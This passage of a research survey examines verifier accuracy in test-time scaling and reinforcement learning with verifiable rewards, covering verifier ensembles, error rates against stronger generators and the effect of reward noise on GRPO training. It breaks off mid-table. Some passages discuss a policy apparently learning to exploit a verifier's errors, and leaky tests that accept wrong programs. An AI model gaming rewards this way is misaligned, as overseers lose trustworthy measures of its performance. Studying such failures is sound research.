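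Whether reasoning is worth the compute depends on how else that compute could be used. In *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter discriminative verifier and compared it with Heimdall, a 32-billion-parameter generative one. A 32-billion-parameter model wrote the candidate solutions. Scoring 32 candidates with the small verifier added 2% to the compute used to write them, while having Heimdall check each one once added about 155%.

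On AIME 2025, picking the response that the small verifier scored highest out of 32 gave an accuracy of 60.8%, below the 66.6% from a simple majority vote. Adding up its scores for all the responses that reached the same answer, and choosing the answer with the highest total, gave 68.8%. With this method, the small verifier beat Heimdall by as much as 15.3 points whenever both systems had the same time budget of less than 22.5 minutes per problem, but Heimdall did better with more time.

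The small verifier did better because it left more compute for writing solutions, not because its verdicts were more accurate. This advantage doesn't fully apply to RLVR, where every response needs its own reward and using a vote to correct individual verdicts would also reward popular wrong answers. A verifier that uses more compute might be worthwhile in RLVR if its individual verdicts are more reliable.

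Montgomery and colleagues also used Math-Verify to label their training data. A verifier trained on such labels can learn Math-Verify's mistakes, such as rejecting correct answers in unfamiliar forms. Making the verifier larger would not remove that error, and might make it reproduce Math-Verify's behaviour more exactly.

Another option is to run the same verifier several times and combine its verdicts. Zhang and colleagues found that this improved their verifier's selections, although it can remove only errors that vary between runs.

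Larger models may benefit less from judging the same response repeatedly. Song and colleagues had Qwen-1.5 models judge each of a set of GSM8K responses 64 times. For most responses, the larger models gave nearly the same verdict every time. Those verdicts could still be wrong, but repeating the judgment would rarely change them.

### Combining different verifiers

Different models are more likely to make different mistakes than repeated samples from one model are. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) introduces Weaver, a system that combines up to 33 existing reward models and language-model judges. Weaver estimates each verifier's reliability and weights its scores accordingly, because a plain average would give poor verifiers as much influence as good ones.

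If the verifiers' mistakes are independent once the correctness of the response is known, their verdicts combine as follows:

$$\frac{P(\text{correct} \mid S_1,\dots,S_m)}{P(\text{incorrect} \mid S_1,\dots,S_m)} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\prod_{i=1}^{m}\frac{P(S_i \mid \text{correct})}{P(S_i \mid \text{incorrect})}$$

If a verifier accepts 90% of correct responses and 60% of incorrect ones, its acceptance multiplies the odds that a response is correct by 1.5. The multiplier rises to 4.5 if the verifier still accepts 90% of correct responses but only 20% of incorrect ones.

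To estimate these rates, Weaver first estimates $\pi$ using labels for only about 1% of the questions. It then finds the error rates that best explain how often each pair of verifiers agrees. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested the system on 100 responses per question from Llama 3.3 70B. The table gives average accuracy over four benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge.

| Method of choosing a response | Average accuracy |
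|---|---|
| Take the first response | 68.4% |
| Majority vote | 72.2% |
| Top-ranked single reward model | 72.7% |
| Plain average of ten top-ranked reward models | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect verifier | 91.9% |

A plain average of the verifiers did worse than a single reward model, so adding verifiers was not enough. Saad-Falcon and colleagues define the "generation-verification gap" as the distance from a perfect verifier. This gap is 4.2 points for Weaver and 19.7 for majority voting. A smaller gap is better under this definition, whereas in *Mind the Gap* a larger gap means the verifier helps more.

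The size of Weaver's gain should be treated with some caution. One refinement sorts questions by the observed ratio of correct to incorrect responses and fits separate weights to each group. Computing that ratio seems to require correctness labels for the test questions, so any result that relies on it probably overstates what Weaver could do with few labels. The independence assumption is also doubtful. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each additional verifier helped less, and they attribute this to correlated errors on hard questions.

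With verifiers of at most 8 billion parameters and an 8B generator, Weaver reached 70.0%, compared with 57.2% for majority voting. The larger set-up reached 87.6% in the same comparison, but both the generator and the verifiers had changed, so the 17.6-point difference doesn't measure the effect of verifier size.

### Fine-tuning a small verifier

Running 33 verifiers takes a lot of compute, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a 400-million-parameter model to reproduce Weaver's combined scores. The model kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy and used 99.97% less compute for verification, or about 97% less when the compute for generating the responses is included.

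The small model was trained on 80% of the data for a task and tested on the other 20%. It was therefore tested only on the kind of question it was trained on, and it may do much worse on other kinds. This matters less in RLVR than for a general-purpose judge, because the trainer knows the training questions in advance. But the policy's responses change during training, and a verifier trained on early responses may not remain accurate on later ones.

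Fine-tuning sometimes helps a larger model more than a smaller one. In the legal study, specialised data helped the 70-billion-parameter model most, perhaps because a larger model can learn more from the same examples. For a narrow task, though, the cheapest way to improve a verifier may be to train it on the kinds of responses it will judge, before paying for a larger one.

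## Do verifiers miss more of the mistakes that stronger models make?

A fixed verifier can become less accurate as the policy trains, because the policy starts to make different mistakes. Verifiers without a reference answer miss more of a stronger model's mistakes. It is less clear whether this holds when the verifier also improves, and there is little evidence either way for verifiers with a reference answer.

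### Fifteen models judging one another

The fullest evidence comes from *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which used 15 models as both generators and verifiers. Fourteen were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the other was GPT-4o. The problems came from 12 benchmarks and included 2,347 in mathematics, 1,196 on college-level knowledge, and 901 in logic and graduate science.

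Each generator produced 64 responses to every problem, and a problem's difficulty was measured by its average pass rate across generators. The verifiers then judged eight of each generator's responses, half of them correct where possible. Each verifier received the problem and the response but no reference answer, and wrote its reasoning before its verdict. A response counted as correct if its final answer was right, even if the reasoning was flawed.

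The verifiers recognised correct responses more reliably on easier problems, but their true negative rate showed no consistent trend with difficulty. Gupta and Joshi cite this paper as reporting a false negative rate of 49.0% on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest. Those figures appear to describe only GPT-4o, the verifier whose verdicts Zhou and colleagues examined to find the cause.

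A verifier without a reference answer often solves the problem itself and compares the results. In one example, Alice and Bob each have a bag containing one ball of each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball to hers. The chance that the bags end up with the same contents is 1/3. Qwen2.5-3B answered correctly, but GPT-4o calculated 1/5 and rejected the answer. GPT-4.1-mini found a mistake in GPT-4o's own solution in 39.1% of the cases where GPT-4o wrongly rejected an answer to a hard problem.

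The other 61% need a different explanation. Verifiers were prompted to identify any mistakes, so they may have rejected right answers that came from bad reasoning. Such lucky answers probably make up a larger share of correct responses on hard multiple-choice questions. Some labels are also debatable. One logic question states that platypuses are mammals and asks whether it follows that they are reptiles. The reference answer is "Uncertain", presumably because no premise says that a mammal can't be a reptile, and Qwen2.5-72B was marked wrong for preferring "No".

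### Stronger generators, fewer detected errors

Unlike problem difficulty, the strength of the generator barely changed how often verifiers accepted correct responses, but verifiers caught a much smaller share of incorrect responses when the generator was stronger. To compare generators on the same problems, Zhou and colleagues measured this share, the true negative rate, only on problems where every generator had produced at least one wrong response, and took one wrong response from each.

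In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong responses but only 17% of Qwen3-32B's, a drop that Gupta and Joshi cite. In most pairs of verifier and generator, the verifier accepted more than 70% of correct responses, and this share approached 100% for the strongest generators. If Qwen2.5-72B accepted at least 70% of Llama-3.1-8B's correct responses, its J (the share of correct responses accepted minus the share of wrong responses accepted) fell from at least 0.38 to at most 0.17.

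The pattern held for nearly all the verifiers and in all three subject areas. It also held when Zhou and colleagues used a 235-billion-parameter verifier, and when they told the verifier to check step by step or solve the problem first. Two Qwen3 models that reasoned at length before judging also showed the decline, though it seems to have been smaller.

Wrong reference answers could explain part of it. When the reference is wrong, a strong generator's correct answer counts as an error, and a verifier that accepts it appears to have given a false positive. Such problems would usually pass the filter, because a generator that solved them would get no credit. But wrong references could explain all of Qwen2.5-72B's 51-point fall only if more than half of the references in the filtered set were wrong.

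### Do strong models hide their mistakes better?

Zhou and colleagues suggest that weak models often contradict themselves, whereas strong models make an early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it. One problem is to find the probability that two people who each pick one of the first six primes get an even sum. Llama-3.1-8B correctly wrote that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but later counted that case as even and concluded that the probability was 1 instead of 13/18. Qwen2.5-72B rejected the response, which it could have done from the contradiction alone, without solving the problem.

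To test this explanation, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini check incorrect responses for three kinds of surface error: self-contradictions, basic mistakes in arithmetic or mathematical facts, and missing final answers. They drew one incorrect response per problem from each generator, out of a pool of 98,782. The share with surface errors fell clearly as the generators grew stronger.

This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it. GPT-4.1-mini, the language model used to find mistakes, may have found fewer in strong models' responses because those mistakes were harder to detect, which is the effect under study. The 15 generators also differ in other ways that could account for the result. A more convincing test would take a single generator's wrong responses and check whether verifiers accept those without surface errors more often than those with them.

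### How much the verifier's own skill helps

Across all the problems, models that solved more of them were also better verifiers, and the relationship was nearly linear. This relationship changed when Zhou and colleagues separated the problems by difficulty. The table gives approximate figures for their examples, with balanced accuracy also converted to J.

| Average pass rate of all models | Verifiers compared | Their own pass rates | Balanced accuracy | J |
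|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30% | Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B | 40% and 60% | 0.70 for both | 0.4 for both |
| 40–50% | A weaker model and Qwen3-32B | 50% and 80% | 0.70 and 0.75 | 0.4 and 0.5 |
| 90–100% | Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B | Nearly 100% for both | About 0.1 apart | About 0.2 apart |

On medium problems, verification improved steadily with solving skill, with a correlation above 0.9. On the easiest problems, two models could both solve nearly all of them and still differ in how well they spotted another model's subtle mistakes.

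On hard problems, verifiers that were better at solving problems were little better at judging answers. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a verifier needs to reach some threshold of skill before it can judge such problems reliably. None of their verifiers was skilled enough to show where that threshold is, or whether accuracy would rise beyond it. "Hard" here means hard for these 15 models, most from 2024 and 2025, and a newer verifier may solve many of the same problems easily.

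A verifier that can't solve a problem may even do worse than chance. Suppose it solves a multiple-choice question with probability $s$ and accepts a response only if the two answers match. If there are $k$ options and wrong answers spread evenly over them, then:

$$J = s - \frac{1-s}{k-1}$$

$J$ is positive only when $s$ exceeds $1/k$, the success rate of a random guess. If there are three options and the verifier never finds the right answer, it rejects every correct response and half of the incorrect ones, so $J$ is −0.5. Zhou and colleagues use this mechanism to explain why balanced accuracy fell below 0.5 on their hardest logic and reading questions. The effect is much weaker with ten options, where the lowest possible $J$ is −0.11.

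### When both models improve

In practice a developer can replace the verifier as the policy gets better. The same simple model shows why that may or may not be enough. Let $s_C$ be the probability that the verifier solves a problem the generator got right, $s_W$ the probability that it solves one the generator got wrong, and $m$ the probability that their answers match when both are wrong. A verifier that solves and compares then has:

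$$J = s_C - (1-s_W)\,m$$

The first term is the true positive rate and the second is the FPR. The values below are hypothetical.

| Generator and verifier | $s_C$ | $s_W$ | $m$ | FPR | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weak models | 70% | 40% | 20% | 12% | 0.58 |
| Two strong models with different weaknesses | 95% | 50% | 20% | 10% | 0.85 |
| Two strong models with the same weaknesses | 95% | 20% | 70% | 56% | 0.39 |

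Better problem-solving raises the true positive rate for both strong pairs, but $J$ falls if the two models still make the same mistakes on the same problems.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing this. The study compared 37 models on nine benchmarks, again without a reference answer, and separated cases where a model judged its own solutions, those of other models in its family, and those of other families. Verifiers that were better at solving the problems accepted more wrong solutions from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families.

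When a model judges its own answers, the generator and verifier are the same model, so they improve together. The rising false positive rate could mean that models favour their own reasoning, but it could also mean that strong models' mistakes are hard for any verifier to spot. The comparison with other families doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because the verifier's strength changes while the set of generators stays mostly the same.

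The FNR fell as models grew larger, so the rising FPR doesn't by itself show that $J$ fell. Lu and colleagues report "verifier gain" rather than $J$, and this is essentially Song and colleagues' generation-verification gap. Better solvers didn't gain more from checking their own work, but a flat gain is compatible with a rising $J$ because the same gain requires a more discriminating verifier when accuracy is already high. Raising accuracy from 50% to 55% requires a verifier that accepts correct responses 1.2 times as often as incorrect ones, whereas raising it from 90% to 95% requires a ratio of 2.1.

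Reasoning models, however, gained almost nothing from judging their own solutions, as the results for Qwen3 and the DeepSeek-R1 models show. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If a model has already checked its work, the mistakes that remain are ones it failed to notice, so a second check by the same model is likely to miss many of them too.

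Training for reasoning also made Qwen models accept more of their own wrong solutions and reject fewer of their own correct ones, but it made them better at judging solutions from other model families. In another test with 12 models, verifiers accepted more wrong solutions from generators whose solutions resembled their own. Similarity may not be the cause, though, since strong models can resemble one another because they are strong.

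No study has tracked $J$ directly as both models improve. On this evidence, $J$ probably does not rise much when a strong reasoning model judges itself, and it may fall. It is more likely to hold steady or rise when the verifier comes from another model family, because the FNR falls without the same increase in FPR.

### Nine judges and two effective votes

Models from different families can still make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority label from 100 people served as the correct answer. If the errors of $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar{\phi}$, their combined vote carries about as much information as this number of independent votes:

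$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

The nine judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of the 1,000 items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Asking them to reason first made their errors more alike and reduced the effective votes to 1.94.

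Using models from different companies helped little. The correlation averaged about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families, and the three most similar pairs all came from different families. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the seven remaining judges together had 1.93 effective votes. This implies an average correlation of about 0.44, so the better judges seem to have shared more of their mistakes.

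These numbers may not apply to checking mathematics, because people often disagree about whether one sentence follows from another, and each judge differed from the majority label on roughly 30% of items. But Kohli also found about two effective votes on a second task, in which the judges chose the better of two responses and the panel was right 92.7% of the time.

Kohli's results are compatible with those of Lu and colleagues. A verifier from another model family may be less likely to accept the generator's mistakes, but adding judges from a third and fourth family may add little information if all the judges miss the same errors.

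### What a verifier adds to a strong generator

A verifier also tends to help less as the generator improves, as mostly happened in Romano and colleagues' legal tests. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to filter responses to maths problems that models solved 70% to 80% of the time on average. This reduced the accuracy gap between Gemma2-27B and Gemma2-9B from 10.3 points to 2.5. Across whole subject areas, filtering more often closed 30% to 50% of the gap between a weak and a strong generator.

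For the strongest generators, neither GPT-4o nor the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B raised accuracy by more than about 10 points as a verifier, so choosing the better one made little difference. On the logic and reading questions, both missed more than half of the strongest generator's wrong responses, and Qwen2.5-7B caught slightly more than GPT-4o.

Strong generators make fewer mistakes for verifiers to remove, but the verifiers also removed few of the mistakes that were there. On the same set of medium-difficulty maths problems, filtering Qwen3-4B's responses with GPT-4o raised their accuracy from 93.8% to 95.4%. If we treat the whole set as a single problem, GPT-4o accepted correct responses only about 1.4 times as often as incorrect ones, so it could have accepted up to 73% of the mistakes. The true ratio may be higher, because filtering can't help on a problem where every response is wrong.

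Verification can still help a lot when the verifier gathers its own evidence. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification*, tested models that search the web to answer obscure questions. On the BrowseComp benchmark, GLM-4.5 needed an average of 75.3 tool calls to find an answer but 18.0 to check one, because when checking it could look up each condition in the question separately.

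Adding a verifier to eight attempts raised GLM-4.5's accuracy from 35.7% to 45% with about 100 extra tool calls. Making more attempts instead raised it only to 40.8%, with about 560 extra calls. The advantage depends on the task. On GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants that mostly needed less searching, K2 made almost as many calls to check an answer (5.8) as to find it (6.2). Zeng and colleagues measured tool calls and final accuracy on a sample of 100 BrowseComp questions, so their results don't show whether the verifier missed more of a stronger model's errors.

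### With a reference answer, and during training

A reference answer removes the main cause of these failures. If the correct answer is 12 and the response gives 15, the verifier can reject the response without finding the missed case that led to 15. In the solve-and-compare model, a verifier with the reference effectively solves every problem, so $s_C$, $s_W$ and $J$ all equal 1, apart from errors in extraction and comparison. There is no obvious reason for its FPR to rise steeply as the generator improves.

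Learned verifiers could still miss more of the mistakes that stronger models make. A stronger model's wrong answer may be closer to the reference, for instance an interval with one endpoint wrongly included, and a verifier could overlook the difference. A verifier that reads the whole response could also accept a wrong answer because the argument for it is convincing. Gupta and Joshi cite a benchmark of reference-based verifiers on which general language models lost about 20 points of accuracy on hard items, compared with 8 for the best systems. This shows that comparing an answer with a reference can be difficult, but not that it gets harder as the generator improves. There is better evidence for a different problem with reference-based checking. Huang and colleagues found that rule-based checkers reject more correct answers from strong models.

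Gupta and Joshi therefore treat a shift in the error rates of reference-based verifiers as a hypothesis. They add that no one has directly measured whether verifiers produce more exploitable false positives during RL than audits on fixed responses suggest. The closest result they cite is that a process reward model became less accurate as training went on.

The results from separate models may not predict what happens in a training run. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B differ in size, data and training method. A policy changes gradually from one starting point and may improve much less. But none of Zhou and colleagues' generators had been trained against the verifiers that judged them, so their mistakes had not been selected for getting past a particular verifier. A direct test would be to save responses to the same problems at several points in a run, have people or a trusted program label them,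 and calculate the FPR and FNR at each point.

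## What do verifier errors do to training when the model cannot exploit them?

Random verifier errors weaken the learning signal but don't reverse it, as long as correct responses receive more reward on average than wrong ones. In theory, the policy learns more slowly but eventually reaches the same accuracy. In experiments, the loss in accuracy has ranged from almost nothing to 30 points. Experiments can differ from the theory because real training runs stop after a limited number of steps, and because two verifiers with the same error rates can give quite different training signals.

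Here, an error is random if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct, not on the question or the wording.

### How random errors shrink the signal

Let $c$ be 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. Since $J$ is the difference between the average rewards of correct and incorrect responses, one formula covers both:

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid c] = \mathrm{FPR} + J\,c$$

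If the policy's pass rate on a question is $p$, the average reward over a large group is $\mathrm{FPR} + Jp$. GRPO subtracts this average from every reward, which removes the constant FPR:

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid c] - \mathbb{E}[r] = J\,(c - p)$$

A perfect verifier would give $c - p$, so random errors multiply the signal by $J$. This scaling is their only effect in Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group's average but doesn't divide by its standard deviation.

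Ordinary GRPO does divide, and errors change the standard deviation as well. The verifier accepts a share $q = \mathrm{FPR} + Jp$ of the responses, so the standard deviation of the rewards is $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$ instead of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The gap between the average advantages of correct and incorrect responses therefore keeps this fraction of its clean size:

$$\alpha = J\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}}$$

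*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) derives this factor and shows that it never exceeds 1. Errors make the rewards vary more without adding information about which responses are right.

### Why harder questions need a lower false positive rate

A verifier with an FPR of 2% and an FNR of 14% has a $J$ of 0.84. The simplest rule-based program that Huang and colleagues tested had an FNR of 14%. The table shows the effect of a verifier with both error rates in a large group.

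| Pass rate | Responses accepted | Share of the clean advantage gap kept | Accepted responses that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.8% | 50% | 30% |
| 10% | 10.4% | 83% | 83% |
| 30% | 27.2% | 87% | 95% |
| 90% | 77.6% | 60% | 99.7% |
| 99% | 85.2% | 24% | Over 99.9% |

At a pass rate of 30%, the errors barely change the standard deviation, so the gap shrinks by roughly $J$. At 1%, the gap shrinks by half, and most accepted responses are wrong.

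Training still moves the policy in the right direction on average, because a correct response has an 86% chance of being rewarded and a wrong one only 2%. But individual updates are much less reliable. In groups of 16 responses, 37% of groups contain at least one reward, while only 13% contain a correct response that the verifier accepted, so nearly two thirds of the updates on this question reward only wrong responses. If the errors are random, these updates push the policy in different directions and mostly cancel over many steps.

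At this pass rate, removing false negatives altogether raises the surviving share of the gap only from 50% to 57%, whereas cutting the FPR to 0.2% raises it to 83%. For at least half of the accepted responses to be correct, the FPR must stay below about 0.9% at a 1% pass rate and below about 0.09% at a 0.1% pass rate. A verifier that works well on school mathematics may therefore have too high an FPR for problems that the policy almost never solves.

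At the other end of the table, where most responses are correct, false negatives cause the harm. When all 16 responses in a group are correct, a perfect verifier gives them equal rewards and the policy doesn't change. If the verifier has a 14% chance of rejecting each correct response independently, it rejects at least one in 91% of these groups, and training then pushes the policy away from a sound solution. Developers therefore need a lower false negative rate if they keep the same questions as the policy improves, or a lower false positive rate if they move on to harder ones.

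### Slower learning or a worse model?

Rad and colleagues model training as a competition between good and bad responses. If $b$ is the probability of a bad response to a question, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noisy rewards, then:

$$\frac{db}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,b^2(1-b)^2$$

Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ determines the direction of change. When $J$ is positive, bad responses disappear. When it is 0, the policy drifts without improving, and when it is negative, bad responses come to dominate. Rad and colleagues summarise the positive case as "rate, not fate", because noise changes how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up.

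False negatives can slow training considerably, though. Late in training, the remaining error after $t$ steps is proportional to $1/t^2$ if the verifier has no false negatives, but to $1/t$ if it has some. With false negatives, cutting the error tenfold therefore takes about ten times as many steps, rather than about three times as many.

To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python code for two epochs (passes through the data) with different amounts of random noise. Accuracy on new problems rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative. But noisy runs with a positive $J$ did not catch up with runs without noise in two epochs. Gupta and Joshi report a score of 20.8 with clean rewards. At a $J$ of 0.3, the score was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

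The formula for $\alpha$ suggests why false positives harm training more than false negatives. At a pass rate of 20%, a verifier with an FPR of 10% and an FNR of 60% keeps 33% of the clean advantage gap. Swapping the two rates leaves $J$ unchanged but lowers this share to 25%, because frequent false positives make the rewards vary more when few responses are correct.

A common addition to GRPO can also lower the accuracy that training eventually reaches. This is the KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from the starting model. El Mansouri and colleagues show that training settles where the push from the reward balances the pull of the penalty:

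$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{J}{\beta\sqrt{q(1-q)}}\right)$$

Here $p_0$ is the starting pass rate and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. From a starting pass rate of 30% with a very heavy penalty ($\beta$ = 2), training with a perfect verifier raises the pass rate to 54%, and training with the $J$ = 0.84 verifier raises it to 50%. With a lighter penalty ($\beta$ = 0.1), both would exceed 99%, so the number of training steps is likely to matter more than the imperfect verifier's lower balance point.

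El Mansouri and colleagues then flipped rewards at random while training five small models with Dr. GRPO. The first two rows show accuracy on GSM8K, and the rest show accuracy on MATH.

| Model | Clean rewards | FPR 10%, FNR 20% ($J$ = 0.7) | FPR 30%, FNR 40% ($J$ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 74.3% | 69.4% | 62.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 65.7% | 59.8% | 50.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.9% | 39.7% | 34.2% |
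| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.8% | 51.0% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.2% | 39.5% | 24.9% |

At a $J$ of 0.3, one model lost 0.2 points and another lost 27.4. The largest loss was 30.7 points, for Llama-3.2-1B at a $J$ of 0.1. Model size doesn't explain the differences, since the 4-billion-parameter model did worst in the right-hand column. Llama-3.2-3B scored higher with more noise than with less, which suggests that results also vary considerably between runs by chance.

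Part of the loss comes from the training set-up. These runs used a fixed number of epochs and a KL penalty but left out clipping, the usual limit on how far one update can change a response's probability. Gupta and Joshi report that restoring clipping in a short test raised the noisy score by about 6 points.

### Errors that affect a whole group at once

Verifier errors do less harm when they affect every response in a group together. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained models on MBPP, a set of short Python problems with three unit tests each. They flipped 10% of the test results, from pass to fail or fail to pass, and varied which results flipped together. The table shows the final score on 90 held-out problems, graded with the correct tests.

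| What flips together | Qwen3-8B | GLM4-9B |
|---|---|---|
| No flips | 88.4 | 88.4 |
| All tests for the whole group | 88.3 | 89.5 |
| One test for the whole group | 88.1 | 86.9 |
| All tests for one response | 86.3 | 83.5 |
| One test for one response | 85.2 | 86.4 |

Most of the noisy settings had only one or two runs, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but the pattern has a good mathematical explanation. Flipping a whole group replaces every reward $r$ with $1 - r$, which reverses the sign of every advantage but leaves its size unchanged. If this happens with probability $f$, the average advantage is $(1-2f)$ times its noise-free value, whatever the pass rate.

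Flipping the reward for each response separately also creates reward differences in groups that should have none. If all eight responses in a group are correct, flipping the whole group makes all eight rewards 0, so the policy doesn't change. Flipping each reward separately with 10% probability leaves the group with unequal rewards 57% of the time. These false differences become more common as the policy improves and more groups are entirely correct.

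With whole-group flips, Qwen3-8B scored within 1 point of clean training at flip rates up to 20%, lost 2.0 points at 30%, and dropped substantially at 40%. These estimates are imprecise, since the 95% confidence interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The noise never flipped the reward's penalty for failing to produce a code block, so some of the improvement may reflect better formatting.

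A real verifier is more likely to reject every correct answer to a question, because it can't parse the reference, than to reverse a whole group. All the rewards are then 0, and the policy learns nothing from that question. Plesner and colleagues calculate what happens when the verifier makes one decision for all the correct responses in a group and another for all the incorrect ones. With an FNR of 14% and an FPR of 2%, the advantages are exactly right in 84.3% of cases, all 0 in 15.4% and reversed in 0.3%. The effect is close to training on a smaller set of questions. Real rejections tend to cluster by question, so their effect probably lies between this case and that of independent errors.

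Lv and colleagues (2025), whose work Gupta and Joshi summarise, also flipped the rewards for whole questions. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with 40% of questions flipped ($J$ = 0.2), compared with 75.9% without noise. At 50%, where $J$ is 0, it didn't learn. The model scored 4.8% before training, but much of its improvement may have come from learning the answer format, because Cai and colleagues measured 52.0% for the untrained maths version of the same model. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues flipped 30% of questions, even though $J$ was higher, at 0.4.

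Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. With Qwen3-30B-A3B as the verifier, Qwen3-8B peaked at 87.1, close to the 90.0 from clean rewards. With a 4-billion-parameter verifier, it peaked at 70.4 and then declined. Both verifiers had a recall above 90%, but the smaller one had lower precision. Each verifier was used in only one run and judged a different policy's responses, so the comparison doesn't show which property caused the gap. The smaller verifier's rewards kept rising while the policy's real score fell, which suggests that the verifier's errors may not have been random and that the policy may have been learning to exploit them.

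### Wrong labels that the model would have guessed

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied errors that repeat. They replaced the reference answers to maths problems with supposedly wrong answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had produced, then trained the same model on them. They found that 16.4% of these labels were correct, because the original reference omitted a valid answer or the checker had missed an equivalent form. Removing these left 12,769 problems. Earlier work had used the unfiltered dataset to argue that RLVR tolerates completely wrong labels.

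Compared with training on clean data, training entirely on the remaining wrong labels lowered scores by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC. That was no better than rewarding the model for giving any boxed answer. The drop was smaller when only some labels were wrong, starting at 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels and growing steadily with their share. Given several attempts per problem, the model trained on wrong labels also solved up to 6.1% fewer problems than it had before training.

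On a question with a wrong label, the verifier rejects every correct answer and accepts any wrong answer that matches, so $J$ is below 0. If 30% of wrong responses match the wrong label, the average $J$ over all questions is 0.87 when 10% of questions have wrong labels, 0.35 when 50% do, and −0.3 when all do.

The model trained entirely on wrong labels still did slightly better than the untrained one when each had a single attempt, although the negative value suggested it would collapse. This is probably because a wrong answer to one question teaches the policy little about the next. The policy can learn that the answer to question 17 is 15 instead of 12, but this gives it no general way to earn reward. Only the features that rewarded responses share, such as putting the answer in a box, carry over to other questions.

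Random integer labels did more harm, leaving the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting score. With these labels, almost no response earns a reward. When one does by coincidence, GRPO gives it a very large advantage, so the few updates that occur are mostly noise.

Label errors in real datasets also harm training. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and corrected 372 of them. Training on the original versions gave accuracy 5% to 12% lower than training on the corrected ones, across five models.

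Naturally occurring false positives can be almost harmless if the policy has no way to produce more of them. Gupta and Joshi cite a 2026 experiment by Zhang, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, in which incomplete unit tests accepted some wrong programs. These tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.20. The share of wrong programs accepted didn't grow over 800 steps.

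### How far the results carry over

These experiments conflict less than their titles suggest. Plesner and colleagues showed that a model can tolerate randomly flipped rewards when the flips are redrawn each time a question comes up, while Zhu and Kang showed that a model loses accuracy when the same questions always have the same wrong reference answers. Tolerance for noise also varies by model, and most of the evidence comes from the Qwen family. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model.

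Qwen's results on older maths benchmarks are hard to interpret. Random rewards, which have a $J$ of 0, added 21.4 points to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score, while correct rewards added 29.1. One explanation is that clipping strengthened the model's existing habit of reasoning in code. Another is contamination: the model had seen the test problems in pretraining. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, it could reproduce the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. According to *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), the gains from noisy and random rewards don't transfer to Llama or OLMo. But *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that spurious rewards did help Llama on two kinds of logic task, so contamination may not be the whole explanation. Until researchers settle the dispute, a good MATH-500 score for a Qwen model is weak evidence that its training tolerated noisy rewards.

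### Repairing false negatives during training

False negatives from ordinary rule-based verifiers do smaller but measurable harm to training. Xu and colleagues trained TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier, to recheck only the answers that the rules reject. Gupta and Joshi report a final average of 51.8% with the rules alone and 54.5% with TinyV added. The policy also learned faster at the start with TinyV. Overall, TinyV added 2.6 to 2.8 points and lengthened each training step by 6%.

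Training with Huang and colleagues' hybrid verifier, which works the same way, gained 2.3 points but took 25.7% longer. Replacing Math-Verify with xVerify as the reward gained only 0.8 points, although xVerify had been far more accurate in its developers' test.

Cai and colleagues had less success with rechecking, which they call an appeal. The table shows average accuracy over six maths benchmarks after training with different rewards.

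| Reward | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No RL | 20.3% | 45.2% | 12.6% | 25.2% |
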